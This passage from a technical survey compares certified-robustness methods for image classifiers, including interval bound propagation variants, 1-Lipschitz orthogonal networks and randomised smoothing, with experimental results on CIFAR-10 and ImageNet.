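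ReLU networks have no such formula for the whole perturbation set, since neurons may switch on or off within it. Mao and colleagues therefore keep each neuron in the state it has for the unperturbed image, drop the neurons that are off, and apply the linear formulas to the rest. This local version is exact for perturbations too small to switch any neuron. On a small MNIST network trained at radius 0.05, its error, measured against an exact solver, was at most 0.5% up to that radius and 2.2% at radius 0.1.

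### Width and depth before training

A new network has random weights, so the contributions along different paths have random signs. The sum of n such contributions typically grows in proportion to √n, while the sum of their sizes grows in proportion to n. For a two-layer linear network with n hidden neurons and Gaussian weights, Mao and colleagues derive an exact formula for the ratio of the expected widths of the two boxes. For large n, it is approximately

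√(π/(2n)).

At a width of 500, the ratio is about 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. A ReLU network's ratio is about √2 times as high, because roughly half its neurons are off, which leaves fewer contributions to cancel.

Depth reduces propagation tightness even more. The ratio for a deep linear network is at most the product of the ratios for successive pairs of layers. With six layers and a width of 500 throughout, it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Scaling the weights down doesn't help, since it shrinks both boxes by the same factor. Researchers usually begin IBP training with weights scaled so that the IBP box keeps a constant width from layer to layer, but this doesn't raise propagation tightness.

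### Width and depth after training

IBP training greatly raises propagation tightness. Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at l∞ radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP, propagation tightness rose with the radius and reached 0.98, while PGD training barely changed it. They also prove that, in linear networks, a small step that reduces the extra loss due to the perturbation does not lower propagation tightness. The experiments are better evidence than the proof, which assumes that changing the weights affects the IBP box proportionally more than the smallest box. That is close to assuming the conclusion.

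To test the effect of depth, Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They measured the share of training images that IBP could certify, which shows how well a network can fit the data under the constraint. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks can represent more functions and should fit better. Propagation tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and then rose. Mao and colleagues conclude that very deep networks fit the data less well because they need strong regularisation to offset their loose bounds. The experiment doesn't rule out that deeper networks were simply harder to train.

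Widening a seven-layer network from half to sixteen times the standard width raised certified accuracy on the training images, though by less with each increase, while propagation tightness fell slowly.

Width helps partly because narrow layers can preserve points but enlarge boxes. Suppose the data lie in a random 100-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. A linear layer with 100 neurons can compress each point, and the next layer can restore it perfectly. But when a box passes through the same two layers, the smallest box around the result is about 8 times as wide as the original on average, and the IBP box is about 64 times as wide. A layer as wide as the input could pass the box on unchanged.

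Widening a network mostly brings small gains in certified accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, doubling the width raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP and from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R, which uses interval bounds only as a mild penalty. At 8/255, IBP's certified accuracy fell slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%. The largest gain was on MNIST at radius 0.1, where widening a narrow, fully connected network's six hidden layers from 100 to 400 neurons each raised certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9%, while propagation tightness fell from 0.87 to 0.80.

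### How much propagation tightness a certificate needs

Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Besides PGD and IBP, they included three methods that combine an attack with bounds:

- COLT uses the DeepZ relaxation to enclose the values a hidden layer can take, and then searches this region for values that raise the loss. It uses no interval bounds.
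- IBP-R adds a penalty to adversarial training. The penalty is the area of the neurons' relaxations, computed from interval bounds, and a stable neuron adds nothing to it.
- SABR computes the IBP loss on a small box inside the perturbation set.

| Method | Propagation tightness, 2/255 | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Propagation tightness, 8/255 | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
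| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so small differences from the other rows may reflect the set-up.

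At both radii, natural accuracy falls as propagation tightness rises. The pattern for certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, IBP-R's certified accuracy is almost 11 points higher than IBP's, even though the IBP box for the IBP-R network is about 30 times too wide. At 8/255, the two methods with the highest propagation tightness have the highest certified accuracy.

A complete verifier can certify a network despite loose interval bounds, as long as the number of unstable neurons is manageable. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SABR, reports the share of neurons that are unstable under interval bounds at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. On average, 65.5% were unstable after PGD training, 3.7% after SABR and 1.2% after IBP. SABR thus removes most of the instability, and IBP's further reduction comes with a large loss of accuracy.

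The same networks show the drawbacks of IBP training. On unperturbed images, only 26.2% of neurons were on after IBP training, compared with 36.5% after PGD and 35.9% after SABR. Müller and colleagues also compared the direction in which each training loss changes the weights with the direction that would reduce the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. The cosine of the angle between these directions, which is 1 when they coincide, was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP. Much of each IBP step therefore narrows the box instead of helping the network classify images correctly.

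### Training on a small box

SABR places a box of radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, around the point that a PGD attack finds, and moves the box inwards if part of it falls outside the perturbation set. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the allowed change ε is 2, and λ = 0.25. If the attack moves the pixel to 102, the box has a radius of 0.5, and its centre moves back to 101.5 so that it runs from 101 to 102. IBP then computes a loss from this box alone. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 the method approaches adversarial training.

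The resulting loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because a worse perturbation may lie outside the small box, but the bounds for the small box are much more accurate. A linear layer widens every box by a constant factor, typically between 10 and 100 in the networks that Müller and colleagues measured. A ReLU layer can shrink small boxes proportionally more than large ones. If a neuron's input is centred on −1 with a radius of 0.5, the neuron stays off and its output has zero width. With a radius of 2, the output runs from 0 to 1. Müller and colleagues prove that when a layer's inputs are more often negative than positive, as they usually are after training, the average output width grows more than proportionally with the input width. Shrinking the initial box to a twentieth of its width should therefore shrink the final box by considerably more than a factor of 20.

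In experiments on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, reducing λ below 1 made the networks more accurate, but IBP soon failed to certify their predictions. Only a complete verifier certified more images as λ fell, and even it certified fewer once λ became very small. The gain therefore depends on having a verifier much stronger than the bounds used in training.

Mao and colleagues found that propagation tightness after SABR training depends mainly on λε, the radius of the small box, and much less on ε. At ε = 2/255, using λ = 0.4 brought propagation tightness below 0.5 and improved both natural and certified accuracy.

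### Mixing losses and splitting the network

MTL-IBP weakens the constraint more directly, through the weight α in its combined loss,

(1 − α)·(PGD loss) + α·(IBP loss),

where both losses use the full perturbation set. The weight α plays the same role as λ in SABR. At 0 the method is adversarial training and at 1 it is IBP training.

TAPS splits the network into two parts. IBP carries the perturbation set through the first part and produces a box of values at the split. A PGD attack then searches this box for the values that cause the highest loss in the second part. The box can lead to an overestimate of the worst loss because it contains values that no image can produce, while the attack can lead to an underestimate because it may miss the worst value in the box, so the two errors partly offset each other. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box. When Mao and colleagues moved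 more ReLU layers into the second part, propagation tightness fell, and natural and certified accuracy rose.

### Why the gains shrink at large radii

On CIFAR-10, all these methods certify far more images than IBP at 2/255 and about as many at 8/255. The table's results come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which uses the retuned versions from *CTBENCH* for the first four rows. CC-Dist and AD-CERT are newer methods in which the network also learns from an adversarially trained one.

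| Training method | Natural accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Natural accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

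At 2/255, certified accuracy is 7.6 to 9.1 points higher than with IBP. At 8/255, it is at most 0.6 points higher, although natural accuracy still improves by up to 6.6 points.

A likely reason is that certification at a large radius requires most of the constraint that IBP imposes. A larger perturbation makes more neurons unstable unless training prevents it. COLT and IBP-R constrain the network only slightly, and at 8/255 they certify fewer images than IBP. In the experiments on the three-layer network, the extra propagation tightness from IBP training reduced certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255) and increased it at radii of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and above.

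The methods that do well at 8/255 are therefore close to IBP. In the comparison of five methods, the SABR network has a propagation tightness of 0.950 at this radius, against 0.977 for IBP, so the effects of tightness on the two networks can't differ much. A better verifier would not separate them either, because existing verifiers already leave very few images undecided on such networks.

### Learning from a robust teacher

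Two methods from 2026 try to recover some of the lost accuracy with knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. It is accurate and hard to attack but almost impossible to certify.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduces CC-Dist, which trains the student to match the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. It builds on CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that averages the margins from the attack and from IBP before computing the loss. CC-Dist likewise averages each student feature's value under attack with its IBP bounds to get an interval. It then penalises the squared distance from the teacher's feature on the unperturbed image to the farther end of this interval. This pulls the student's features towards the teacher's and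 narrows their bounds.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist raised CC-IBP's average natural accuracy over six training runs from 79.8% to 81.6% and its average certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, natural accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.9% and certified accuracy from 26.5% to 27.6%. The student did not become as hard to verify as its teacher. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, one student had a certified accuracy of 64.4% at 2/255, while its teacher had 1.2%.

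AD-CERT, the method proposed in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, is simpler. It keeps the IBP half of the MTL-IBP loss and replaces the PGD half with a term that trains the student to match, on the attacked image, the class probabilities that the teacher assigns to the unperturbed one. The usual adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin between class scores grows, but the new term is lowest at a finite margin. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, for example, that margin is log 9, or about 2.2. The paper suggests that such finite targets make the loss smoother, but doesn't test this separately.

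Attacking the student during training is essential for its robustness. In a test at 8/255 without any IBP loss, a student that matched the teacher only on unperturbed images had an adversarial accuracy of 0.5%. A student trained with the attack reached 41.6%, close to the teacher's 42.5%.

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the table at both radii, but it leads the next best method by less than half a point. That is about as large as the uncertainty in CC-Dist's average over six runs (±0.2 points at 2/255 and ±0.5 at 8/255). When AD-CERT and CC-Dist were compared using the same teacher, training pipeline and verifier, AD-CERT had a much larger lead at 2/255, 65.2% to 59.8%. However, CC-Dist reached 64.4% with its own teacher and settings, so most of this lead probably comes from the set-up.

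Distillation has helped little at large radii. At 8/255, CC-Dist raised natural accuracy by about one point, but any change in certified accuracy was within the variation between runs. Adding distillation to SABR or MTL-IBP did no better. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* attributes this partly to the gap between teacher and student. At 2/255, the teacher's natural accuracy was 88.2% and the student's was 81.6%, but at 8/255 they were 78.2% and 55.1%. The paper also suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at 8/255, because SortNet, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, certifies 40.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at that radius.

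## When do networks with a small Lipschitz constant succeed?

SortNet can be certified without interval bounds because its known Lipschitz constant L converts the margin into a certified radius. For l2 perturbations, this radius is margin/(√2·L), so a margin of 0.3 with L = 1 gives 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. Most l2 experiments on networks with a small Lipschitz constant start at a test radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, so an image with this margin counts as certified there. The required margin rises from 0.20 at 36/255 to 0.60 at 108/255.

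A network with a small Lipschitz constant succeeds when it can still produce large margins on most images. Larger networks and more training images have made this much easier under the l2 norm. Under the l∞ norm, a larger network doesn't help unless it uses a different kind of neuron.

### Keeping the bound close to the true constant

The product of the layer constants is usually a poor bound on L because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so L = 1, but each layer has a constant of 10 and the product is 100. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. The product also grows quickly with depth, reaching about 3,300 for twenty layers with a constant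 of 1.5 each.

Ordinary training also makes the true L large. Brau and colleagues examined the neighbourhood of one CIFAR-10 image in two networks. In ResNet-56, an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin was 10.2 at the image and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. L must therefore be at least 103, so even the exact constant could not certify a radius above about 0.07. The other network was 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its L was at most 1, and had a certified radius of about 0.24.

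Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which gives every linear layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. The usual way to find this value is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. Brau and colleagues warn that power iteration approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate of L is too small and the certified radii are too large. Gram iteration avoids this error by approaching the value from above.

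Even if the Lipschitz constants of the layers multiply to 1, this product is a loose bound when the layers shrink most of what passes through them. If each of 32 layers multiplies a difference between two images by 0.9, only 3% of it reaches the scores. The margin is then tiny, but the certificate is still computed as if the scores could change at a rate of 1. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of every vector. A stack of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, equal to the product of the layer constants.

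The activation function should preserve lengths too. ReLU turns (−4, 3), which has length 5, into (0, 3), which has length 3. MaxMin, a common replacement, sorts each pair of neurons and gives (3, −4), which still has length 5. It is the simplest case of GroupSort, which can also sort larger groups.

### Training orthogonal layers

Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. One remedy is to add a penalty that pulls the weights back towards orthogonality, but this leaves them only approximately orthogonal. Another is to train an unrestricted matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one by a fixed formula. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

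W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. The matrix W reverses the part of the input that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 0), for example, W turns (x₁, x₂) into (−x₁, x₂). A reflection preserves length, so W is orthogonal for every such V with independent columns.

Two earlier methods, SOC and LOT, approximate an orthogonal layer iteratively, and the approximation can fail. Lai and colleagues found that LOT did not reach an orthogonal matrix from a common random initialisation, even with five times the recommended number of steps. Their block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer doesn't need this approximation.

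Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position. Making the filter orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues therefore use a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, then make each matrix orthogonal.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids convolutions. A small single-channel filter with wrap-around edges preserves the length of every image only if it has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%.

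LipNeXt also has no conversion formula. Each training step multiplies an orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. The program approximates this rotation with a few terms of a series and, once per pass through the data, replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Brau and colleagues note that these shortcuts, together with 16-bit arithmetic, mean that L is valid only if training is numerically accurate enough. But the shortcuts also make large networks practical to train. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass on eight graphics processors, while BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, took 10.5 minutes with only 86 million.

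The type of layer has a small effect on the results. Lai and colleagues tested seven types in the same architecture, with the same loss and generated training images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 ranged from 76.4% with LOT to 78.3% with BRO. LOT's score also reflects a smaller network, which had two main layers instead of twelve because LOT needs more memory. A better layer mainly makes it possible to train a bigger network. So far this applies to convolutions and shifts but not to attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable radii.

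### Whether these networks underfit

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't restrict which images a network can classify correctly. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same predictions, as Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss*. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it reached 99.96% accuracy, which requires a very complicated decision boundary.

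The division also shrinks the margins. In the ResNet-56 example, it reduces the margin from 10.2 to at most 0.1, and the certified radius is still no more than 0.07. Success therefore depends on whether a 1-Lipschitz network can have large margins on many images at once.

Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network's limited capacity prevents it from reaching large margins. In their experiments, no training image had a margin above 2, even when the loss rewarded large margins more strongly. They also derive a lower bound on the training loss from the network's capacity, but with their own estimate of that capacity, the bound is far below zero for CIFAR images, so it doesn't establish the claim. The data also limit margins. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, their margins under a 1-Lipschitz network can add up to at most √2·D, however large the network is.

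Experiments on ImageNet give better evidence of underfitting. Hu and colleagues trained 32-layer networks on 400 of its classes and certified them at an l2 radius of 1. They widened the layers to double the number of parameters four times, from about 64 million to a billion, and certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2% and 30.0%. Each doubling added about as much as the one before, so the smaller networks were evidently too small. Adding layers helped less, much as it does under IBP. At a fixed width, going from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 layers gave 26.8%.

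On the full ImageNet dataset, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters certifies 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255, with a natural accuracy of 57.0%. BRONet certifies 37.6%, or 40.7% if its training set includes two million generated images. LipNeXt is more than twenty times as large as BRONet, but at this radius it improves on BRONet only slightly more than the extra data does. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, which Kai Hu and co-authors introduced in 2023. The LiResNet in this comparison has only 51 million parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of LipNeXt's design from that of its size.

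### How the loss divides up the margin

If a network cannot give every image a large margin, the loss function determines which images get one. Béthune and colleagues study this with the usual cross-entropy loss for two classes,

log(1 + exp(−τ·s)),

where s is the score in favour of the correct class, so that a negative s is an error. The temperature τ is 1 by default. An ordinary network can make its scores as large as it likes, so τ hardly matters, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot.

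At τ = 1, raising the score of a misclassified image with s = −0.3 reduces the loss only 1.35 times as fast as raising the score of a correctly classified one with s = 0.3. Training may therefore leave some images misclassified to enlarge the margins of many others. At τ = 20, the ratio is about 400, so training concentrates on the misclassified images.

As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average of s. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong on almost half of all inputs, even if the classes do not overlap. As τ grows, accuracy approaches the highest possible, but the margins shrink. With a suitable τ, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10. Béthune and colleagues attribute these networks' reputation for inaccuracy partly to the default τ.

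AOL, an earlier 1-Lipschitz network, was trained with a loss that favours large margins, and it certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255. BRONet certifies 42.5% at this radius, but its natural accuracy is 81.6%, 10 points higher than AOL's.

Lai and colleagues designed a loss called logit annealing, which gives less weight to images that already have ample margins. It subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by T and converts them to probabilities. If p is the resulting probability of the correct class, the loss is

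−T·(1 − p)^β·log p.

In logit annealing, the factor (1 − p)^β shrinks as the margin grows. With two classes and the settings ξ = 2, T = 0.75 and β = 5, it multiplies the loss by 0.61 at a margin of 0.3 but by only 1/32 at a margin of 2. An earlier method subtracts a multiple of the margin from the loss, so increasing a margin that is already large still lowers the loss. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the earlier method and 0.284 with logit annealing.

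The new loss, logit annealing, improved BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet more than the new BRO layer did. Starting from LiResNet, Lai and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6% by changing the loss, to 37.1% by also changing how the network reduces the image size, and to 37.6% by adding BRO layers. The loss helps less consistently at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 108/255, it lowered certified accuracy from 42.7% to 40.7% for a smaller BRONet and from 43.0% to 42.5% for a larger one.

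### What generated images add

On CIFAR-10, having too few training images becomes a problem before having too few parameters does. The table shows natural accuracy and certified accuracy at three l2 radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Natural | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
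| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated training images, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt raised its natural accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which robustness on the training images no longer carries over to new ones. Béthune and colleagues had suggested that 1-Lipschitz networks could be made very large without this risk, because the number of examples that guarantees a given test accuracy doesn't depend on the network's size. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are evidently too few for that guarantee to help.

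Diffusion models, which generate new images resembling their training data, can supply more training examples. For CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues used four million generated images, with three for every real image in each training batch. This raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at 36/255 and by 12.0 points at 108/255. Generated images also allowed LipNeXt to grow to 512 million parameters without losing certified accuracy. On ImageNet, which has far more real images, adding two million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by less, about 3 points at 36/255.

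The returns from adding generated images diminish quickly. According to Brau and colleagues, certified accuracy keeps rising with the number of generated images, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points. Going from 50,000 images to four million takes more than six doublings, which at that rate would add over 30 points, but BRONet gained at most 12. Either the rate falls as the dataset grows or a generated image helps much less than a real one. Even at a constant rate, each further 5 points would require as many new images as the training set already contains.

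### Why the same design fails under l∞

Converting an l2 certificate into an l∞ one makes the radius much smaller, as it does for smoothing. On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an l∞ radius of only 0.65/255, and an l∞ radius of 2/255 requires an l2 radius of about 111/255. The largest LipNeXt network in the table certifies 55.8% of images at an l2 radius of 108/255, so this conversion can certify at most 55.8% at an l∞ radius of 2/255. AD-CERT certifies 65.1% at that l∞ radius without any generated images.

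The loss comes mainly from converting l2 certificates into l∞ certificates. Under an l∞ attack at 2/255, a BRONet trained without generated images still classified 68.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, more than SABR or STAPS in the same comparison. But its l2 certificates can certify at most 42.5% of the images against such attacks.

Limiting L directly in the l∞ norm forces a layer that mixes pixels to shrink some differences between inputs. Averaging two pixels, for example, halves a change in just one of them. Rotations and reflections can mix pixels while preserving every l2 length, but the only square matrices that preserve every l∞ length are those that just reorder coordinates and flip signs.

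Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) show how severe this can be in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. They consider standard Lipschitz networks, in which each neuron applies an activation to a weighted sum. To keep the l∞ Lipschitz constant at 1, the absolute values of each neuron's weights must sum to at most 1. The inputs are lists of d zeros and ones, and the label is a Boolean function of them, such as logical OR, which is 1 if any input is 1. Any two different lists are 1 apart in l∞ distance, so a classifier can be robust on all of them at every radius below 0.5.

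For OR, a short argument shows that a standard Lipschitz network cannot get close to this. Take the list of all zeros and the d lists that contain a single 1, and consider what happens when one input switches from 0 to 1:

- A neuron in the first layer changes by at most the size of its weight for that input. These sizes add up to at most 1, so the change is at most 1/d on average over the d possible switches.
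- A neuron in the next layer adds up such changes with weights whose sizes again total at most 1. Its average change is therefore also at most 1/d, and the same holds at every later layer.
- The switch has to turn a margin of at least m for class 0 into a margin of at least m for class 1. The two scores together must move by 2m, but on average they move by at most 2/d, so m is at most 1/d.

Under l∞, the certified radius is half the margin, so it cannot exceed 1/(2d) on all these lists. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has d = 3,072 inputs, this limit is about 0.04/255. Adding neurons or layers does not raise it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to some dataset for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many inputs are 1.

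Classes of photographs usually differ in many pixels at once, and a weighted sum can add up many small changes, so the theorem sets no limit for CIFAR-10 itself. It does show that standard Lipschitz networks cannot compute the maximum of d inputs, even though that function has an l∞ constant of 1. On inputs between 0 and 1, any such network has a worst-case error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d), while always answering 0.5 has a worst-case error of 1/2.

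Networks with MaxMin activations can compute a maximum by comparing inputs in pairs, but Zhang and colleagues prove that some Boolean functions require a depth proportional to d. The l∞-distance network avoids this depth requirement by using neurons that compute the largest absolute difference between any input and its corresponding weight, then add a bias. Changing each input by at most r changes a neuron's output by at most r, so the weights need no restriction. A single neuron with all its weights set to zero computes OR on binary inputs. Two layers can represent any Boolean function.

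SortNet generalises this design. It sorts the differences by size and adds them up with weights that fall by a constant factor from one to the next, so the largest counts most. Zhang and colleagues estimate this sum by random sampling during training, which avoids sorting. On a reduced version of ImageNet, SortNet exceeded the previous best certified accuracy and trained 22 times faster. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it also beat the IBP-based methods.

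### Robustness that the Lipschitz bound misses

Scaling up networks has reduced underfitting at small l2 radii but has helped less at larger ones. With generated images in the training data, doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 points at a radius of 36/255, but by less than one point at 72/255 and 108/255.

Many images without a certificate at these radii may still be robust. Lai and colleagues used AutoAttack to attack a BRONet with 37 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and compared the results with the network's certificates.

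| l2 radius | Certified accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2% |

At the two larger radii, the undecided share is far higher than after IBP-based training. A Lipschitz certificate assumes that the margin falls at the fastest rate L allows, all the way to the decision boundary. If the margin around an image falls at half that rate, the image is robust to twice its certified radius. Orthogonal layers allow the network as a whole to reach this maximum rate, but they don't make the margin fall that fast around every image.

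For two classes, there is always a 1-Lipschitz function without this slack. Its score is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, and Béthune and colleagues show that its certificates are exact. Building the most accurate such classifier would require knowing the best possible decision boundary in advance. More parameters can help a network approximate this function, but they don't guarantee that training will find it.

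## When does randomised smoothing succeed?

Randomised smoothing gets its guarantee from adding noise to the input, so unlike a Lipschitz network, it doesn't need limits on the classifier's weights. If p(x) is the probability that the base classifier returns a given class on noisy copies of x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This bound holds for every base classifier, but the certificates are only useful if the classifier still recognises images under the noise needed to certify against the perturbation. This is feasible for l2 perturbations even on ImageNet, but much harder for l∞ perturbations of large images.

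### Why any base classifier will do

The radius formula assumes the worst case for a perturbation δ of length r, which is a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. To show that no other boundary is worse, Cohen and colleagues consider every set of noisy images that the base classifier could label A, the top class, and that has probability p_A under noise centred on x. They look for the set with the least probability under noise centred on x + δ.

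The worst set therefore consists of the images with the lowest ratio of shifted to original probability density. For a noisy image z, this ratio is

exp((δ·(z − x) − r²/2)/σ²),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst set is thus everything up to some distance t in that direction, and its boundary is flat. The noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, so the set has probability p_A if t = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). The perturbation moves the centre of the noise towards this boundary by r, and class A keeps its majority as long as r is less than t. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, for example, t = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. With more than two classes, the same argument also limits how much the runner-up can gain, which gives the formula with two probabilities.

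The bound is exact for a linear base classifier, whose boundary really is flat.

The proof requires the base classifier to treat a noisy image the same way wherever the noise is centred. A program that cleans up the image before classification meets this condition. However, *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding some noisy copies before the vote can invalidate the formula. In one of its examples, the input is a single number and σ = 1. A filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which count as class 0, and above 1, which count as class 1. At an input of −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

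The error arises because the share of surviving votes is a ratio, and a perturbation changes how many copies survive as well as how they vote. Khilji and colleagues correct it by including the discarded copies in the total. The probabilities are then 18.4% for class 0 and 13.6% for class 1, and the formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1. They also prove that no positive radius computed from the surviving votes alone is valid for every filter. The ordinary formula remains valid if the filter keeps a convex set of images. A released confidence filter isn't guaranteed to do this, and they found predictions that change inside its supposedly certified radius.

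### The cap that sampling sets

The cap of 3.8σ for 100,000 unanimous votes comes from the remaining uncertainty about p_A. If the base classifier returns A with probability p_A, the chance that n copies all vote for A is p_Aⁿ. For an allowed failure probability α, a unanimous vote therefore rules out only those values of p_A for which p_Aⁿ is below α. The lower confidence limit is α^(1/n), and the largest possible radius is

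σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the confidence limit is 0.99993, which gives the 3.8σ cap. The cap rises very slowly with the number of copies. A million copies give about 4.3σ, and reaching 5σ needs about 24 million, which would take more than seven hours per image at the speed of the 2019 ImageNet experiments. With 100,000 copies, reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the cap only to 3.6σ.

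The number of samples limits the radius much less when the vote is not unanimous. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the uncertainty in p_A reduces the radius only from 2.33σ to 2.29σ.

Making a prediction without a certificate takes far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies. The procedure abstains if the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of the images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An adversary can also force it to abstain with a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The certificate rules out a change in the ideal vote's answer within that radius, but it doesn't guarantee that a small sample will produce an answer.

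### How much noise to add

For a given vote, every certified radius is proportional to σ, but more noise also makes the vote less reliable. The table shows this trade-off in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results.

| Noise σ | Natural accuracy | Largest possible radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.95 | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1.9 | 37% at radius 1 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 3.8 | 12% at radius 3 |

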